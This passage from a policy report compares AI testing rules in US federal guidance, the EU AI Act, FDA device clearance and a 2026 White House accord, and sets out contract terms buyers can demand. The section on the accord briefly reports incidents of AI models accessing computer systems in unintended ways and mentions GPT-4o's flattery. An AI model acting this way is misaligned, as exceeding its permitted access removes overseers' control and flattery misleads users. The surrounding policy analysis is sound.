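| System, designer and version | RUGs, designed by interRAI; the software company installed a version that ignored diabetes |
| Tests before use, and results | To be completed by the department, including who gained and lost hours |
| Faults found later | Wrong hours for hundreds of people because of a mistake over cerebral palsy |
| Time from first complaints to shutdown | More than two years |
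| What ended it | A court ruling about public notice, then the legislature |
| What replaced it | Another system that used algorithms |
| Conditions for using it again | Under the ruling, proper public notice; no accuracy requirement |

The last row would be the most useful to another state because it shows that the court did not settle whether the algorithm was accurate. Neither supporters nor critics can therefore cite the ruling as a test of its accuracy.

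Organisations may resist keeping such records because a public account of what went wrong could help people sue. An agency that has to publish one might prefer to keep a bad system running, and requiring a record only when a system ends would strengthen that temptation. It would be better to open a record for every system at launch, before anything has gone wrong.

Researchers could also find out whether missing tests predict failure by following tested and untested systems from launch, instead of starting with scandals and working backwards. If owners withdrew 8 percent of untested systems and 3 percent of tested ones within five years, a study would need about 325 of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The researchers should also run the same test on a random sample of the systems still in use in each group, so that a system doesn't count as a success just because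 its owner never looked for faults.

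## Rules that require testing before use

Organisations that use AI systems have mostly been free to decide whether to test them. Four sets of rules in the United States and the European Union limit that freedom, although one is voluntary and another won't apply until December 2027.

| | US federal memorandum M-25-21 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | US 510(k) route for medical devices | White House accord |
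|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must be tested | Expected real-world results | Performance against thresholds set in advance | Likeness to a device already on sale | Whether a company's safety controls work |
| Who tests | The agency | Usually the provider | The manufacturer | The company, then an auditor it hires |
| Deadline | Before use; 3 April 2026 for existing uses | Before sale or use, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Before sale | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing |
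| Who sees the results | The official who accepts the risk | Regulators, on request | The FDA, which publishes a summary | A committee of the company's board |
| What happens on failure | The agency must stop the use or get a waiver | The provider must fix the system or face penalties | The manufacturer can't sell the device by this route | The company is expected to fix the problem |

### Federal agencies

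Memorandum M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires US agencies to test high-impact AI before they use it. Even if the supplier won't share its code or data, the agency still has to test the system. It can question the system and observe the answers, or send test cases to the supplier and get the results back. The second method is weaker, because the supplier sees the questions and runs the test. An agency that relies on it should at least keep the correct answers to itself and use new cases each time.

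The agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the system's expected benefit with the existing process, as Amsterdam compared its model with its caseworkers. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The official who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments and sign, so if the system fails, there is a record of who knew about any doubts.

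The memorandum sets no pass mark, however. It requires a plan to stop using AI that is not "performing at an appropriate level", but lets each agency decide what that level is. An agency could find that only one in ten of a fraud model's flags is right, decide that this is appropriate, and keep using the model. The memorandum's testing rules don't require the agency to publish the result.

The memorandum's definition of AI also leaves out systems that follow only rules written by people. Arkansas's first home-care algorithm was one, so the memorandum would not have covered it even if a federal agency had run it. This gap is strange, since fixed rules can do as much harm as machine learning and are usually easier to test.

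Agencies can lawfully avoid the requirements in two ways. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the agency's chief AI officer approves it, and people can opt out where possible. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. Each waiver needs a written justification, a report to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, a public summary and a yearly renewal.

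### What agencies did by the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done. These were some of the results:

| Agency | What it changed | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Retired four high-impact uses or returned them to the pre-deployment stage | Nothing in its inventory; it filled in every compliance field for 90 others |
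| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short | Nothing that it reported |
| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short | Independent review and monitoring plans for its one high-impact use |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot | Information about appeals for its two remaining uses |
| Environmental Protection | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact | Some requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
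| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact | Not clear; it did not respond |

Veterans Affairs and State therefore stopped or rolled back a total of five uses, and Labor and NASA stopped or rolled back an unknown number. No government-wide total seems to be available. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories. Homeland Security uses one of the most controversial systems, Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and identify them using biometric databases.

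According to FedScoop, the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. It had waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it also classed the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it needed no waiver. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to The National Law Review.

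An agency may be more tempted to reclassify a system than to seek a waiver, because reclassifying removes all the requirements at once and doesn't need yearly renewal. Reclassifying can also be correct. For example, an office assistant that drafts emails is not normally the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But the assistant could become high-impact if staff start asking it which applications to reject, so the agency has to check how people actually use it.

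Veterans Affairs withdrew or rolled back four of its about 94 deployed high-impact AI uses, or 4 percent. The rate may be this low because nearly all of its systems were good or because the requirements were easy to meet, and a completed inventory field is consistent with either explanation.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU AI Act has a stricter testing rule. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider of a high-risk system must test it before release "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The provider is, roughly, the organisation that develops the system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. So it must choose a measure and a pass mark before testing, which OpenAI didn't do for its text detector in 2023. The provider must also reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to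 be acceptable".

In most cases, the provider chooses the measure, sets the passing score and decides whether the system has met it. For example, a company selling software that ranks job applicants could measure how often the software agrees with past recruiters, set the passing score at 70 percent and pass, without finding out whether the highest-ranked applicants do the job well. A regulator could object that this measure doesn't suit the software's purpose, but only if it reviews the test.

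Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, a law firm's copy of the relevant text, says that providers of most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses assess the systems themselves before use, without an outside assessor. In this procedure, described in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its quality management system and examines its technical documents. A provider could therefore test the wrong property, document the test well, and still judge itself compliant. Some biometric systems need an outside assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* assigns this assessment to a public regulator if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

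The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the bodies that oversee assessments.

A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. That date appears in a paragraph about systems that predate the duties, so a city that launches a new system in 2028 may not have until 2030 to comply. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, nevertheless gives 2030 as the date for all high-risk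 systems intended for public authorities.

The exemption gives companies a reason to leave faults in place, because fixing a serious one could bring the full duties into force. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 may never have to test it under Article 9 if it doesn't change the design, and Cooley notes that it can keep selling copies of the same model. Under a similar rule, Epic would have had to test the improved version of its sepsis software but not the original.

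The 2026 amendments make it easier to test for bias. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The amendments extend this permission to organisations that use the systems. A city that bought a welfare model could compare the model's error rates across ethnic groups instead of relying on the supplier's figures.

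National authorities will enforce most of the duties. The Commission's AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. It can order access to these systems, appoint its own auditors, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover until the company complies.

### Medical devices in the United States

Most AI medical devices reach American hospitals through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer picks a similar device already legally on sale and shows the FDA that the new one is "substantially equivalent". The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not make the new device less safe or effective. The evidence can come from laboratory tests or stored scans. The route generally does not require a prospective study,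 in which clinicians use the device on new patients and researchers record the results.

A new device's similarity to an older one is only as reassuring as the evidence for the older one. If nobody tested the older device on patients, the similarity doesn't show that either device helps them. Small losses in performance can also add up over successive devices. If each device can be two percentage points less sensitive than the one before it and still count as equivalent, and the first catches 90 percent of tumours, the sixth could catch only 80 percent.

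The route makes sense for minor changes. A company that makes its scan reader run faster shouldn't have to repeat a clinical trial. The route is harder to defend for software that gives doctors a new kind of advice, because testing on stored scans can't show how doctors will respond to that advice.

Under one proposed reform, the FDA would clear a device as it does now, but the clearance would expire unless the manufacturer supplied data confirming that the device works in patients. Hospitals would still get new devices quickly, and the manufacturer would have a strong reason to finish its study. The first check should probably come at around 12 months, because Lee and colleagues found that 43 percent of recall events came within a year of clearance.

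A fixed deadline would be hard to meet for rare diseases, since a small company might take years to find enough patients. The FDA could instead set the number of cases required and a final date. It would also have to let a clearance expire when the data were missing, even if hundreds of hospitals had come to depend on the device.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a two-page accord on the most capable AI models. The accord describes four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it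 again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. The accord also covers incidents in which models access computer systems in unintended ways, which three of the signatories had recently reported.

The accord had no dates until the companies met officials on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. It will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

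Auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also write the standards, and an auditor hired in December may start before there are any to apply. The auditor could usefully comment on the drafts, but it would then be judging the company against standards it had helped write.

The accord covers the controls on a model rather than the quality of its answers. An auditor might count flattery like GPT-4o's as an alignment failure, but would probably not check whether a city's chatbot gives correct legal advice. Organisations that build on these models will still need to run their own tests.

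Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord's first deadlines fall three months after the signing, while the EU's high-risk duties will begin more than three years after the AI Act entered into force.

### What buyers can demand

A buyer doesn't have to wait for a law. It can put testing in the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale. Access to every score and the right to publish are the most important terms, for the reasons that emerged from tests of Epic's sepsis model. Several others are worth asking for:

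| Term | What it should say | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The supplier hands over all its test results, with the version tested and the number of cases | Showing only the best of many results |
| Fault notices | The supplier reports serious faults found by other customers within five working days | Each customer discovering the same fault alone |
| Updates | The buyer can keep the old version until it has tested the new one | An untested system under a familiar name |
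| Exit | The buyer can leave without a fee if the system misses an agreed mark, and gets its data back in a usable form | Paying for a system that it has had to switch off |

Like a stop condition, the exit term needs a threshold, a sample size and a date. For example, the contract could let a hospital leave if the system catches fewer than 85 percent of 400 consecutive real cases in its first year. This test would have less than a 1 percent chance of failing a system that truly catches 90 percent of cases, or of passing one that truly catches 80 percent.

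The Office of Management and Budget advises agencies to keep enough rights over their data in their contracts, avoid terms that lock them in to one supplier, and stop suppliers from training commercial products on government data without express permission. The EU's AI Office can publish free model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and the companies that supply their components. The model terms are voluntary and leave trade secrets protected, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

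Trade secrets are a weak reason to refuse testing, because a buyer can measure a system's errors from its outputs without seeing any code. A supplier has a stronger reason to ask to see bad results before they are published, since the buyer may have set the system up wrongly. Thirty days would be enough for the supplier to check the setup and reply.

A small hospital may have no power to insist on any of this, particularly if its records vendor is the only practical supplier. Several hospitals negotiating together would have more power. Normally only the buyer and the supplier can enforce even a good contract, a limit that a law doesn't have. A welfare recipient whom a model wrongly flags usually can't enforce it, and a city embarrassed by its purchase may choose not to.

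### Objections to testing rules

Agencies and companies can meet a testing rule on paper without learning anything about the system. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory listed the independent review as unfinished. This is more likely when teams only have to report whether testing took place, because a team that has asked a chatbot ten easy questions can truthfully answer yes.

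Empty compliance would be harder if the form required the pass mark, the date it was set, the number of test cases, and the result. Somebody could still invent the numbers, but that would be fraud, and an inspector who reran 50 of the cases would have a good chance of noticing. Even the present federal rule had some effect, since agencies retired or rolled back several uses around the deadline, though a few might have ended anyway.

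A more serious worry is that the six companies in the White House accord will choose and pay their own auditors. ProPublica reported in 2026 on a closely similar arrangement in cloud security, where companies that want to sell cloud services to the US government generally hire and pay the firms that assess their security. In both cases, a firm known for failing its clients may soon have fewer of them.

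An auditor paid by its client can still produce an accurate audit, and it can lose its reputation if it approves a dangerous system. But that risk deters bad audits only if the public can find out which auditor approved which system. Under the accord, audit reports go to a board committee, so each company should at least publish its auditor's name, what the auditor examined and which parts the company withheld.

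It would be better still if someone other than the company chose the auditor. The EU's AI Office, for example, can appoint its own. Random second audits would also help. If a regulator rechecked one audit in ten, an auditor that had approved ten faulty systems would have about a 65 percent chance of having at least one rechecked. With only six companies in the accord, the government could afford to recheck every audit.

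Small suppliers have reason to complain about the cost of testing, because a test costs the same however few customers they have. A $100,000 test adds $200 per customer for a company that supplies 500 hospitals, and $20,000 for one that supplies five. The EU has responded with simpler documentation and lower maximum fines for smaller firms, and with sandboxes, where companies can try out systems under a regulator's supervision. Each member state must have a sandbox by August 2027.

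It is reasonable to give small suppliers simpler paperwork, but not a lower pass mark, because missed sepsis harms a patient just as much when the supplier has only 20 employees. It makes more sense to make testing cheaper, which public bodies could do by maintaining shared sets of test cases, kept secret from suppliers. The amount of testing could also depend on how many people a system affects and how badly, whatever the size of the company.

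Testing rules can also delay useful systems, and the EU has partly conceded this by postponing its own. Providers had a fair complaint, because without agreed standards they can't be sure their tests will satisfy a regulator. But a company can measure how often its software rejects qualified applicants without a European standard. The EU could have kept the original deadline for running a test and reporting the result, and postponed only the penalties for using the wrong method.

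American agencies have less reason to complain of being rushed. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, under the previous administration. The federal memorandum allows a waiver or a pilot when a system is urgently needed, which is a sensible way to avoid delay. But the exemption for pilots is too loose, because it sets no maximum size or length and a welfare applicant can't easily opt out of the system that handles the application. Limiting pilots to 500 people and three months, and requiring results before any extension, would let an agency start quickly without turning the pilot into an untested launch.
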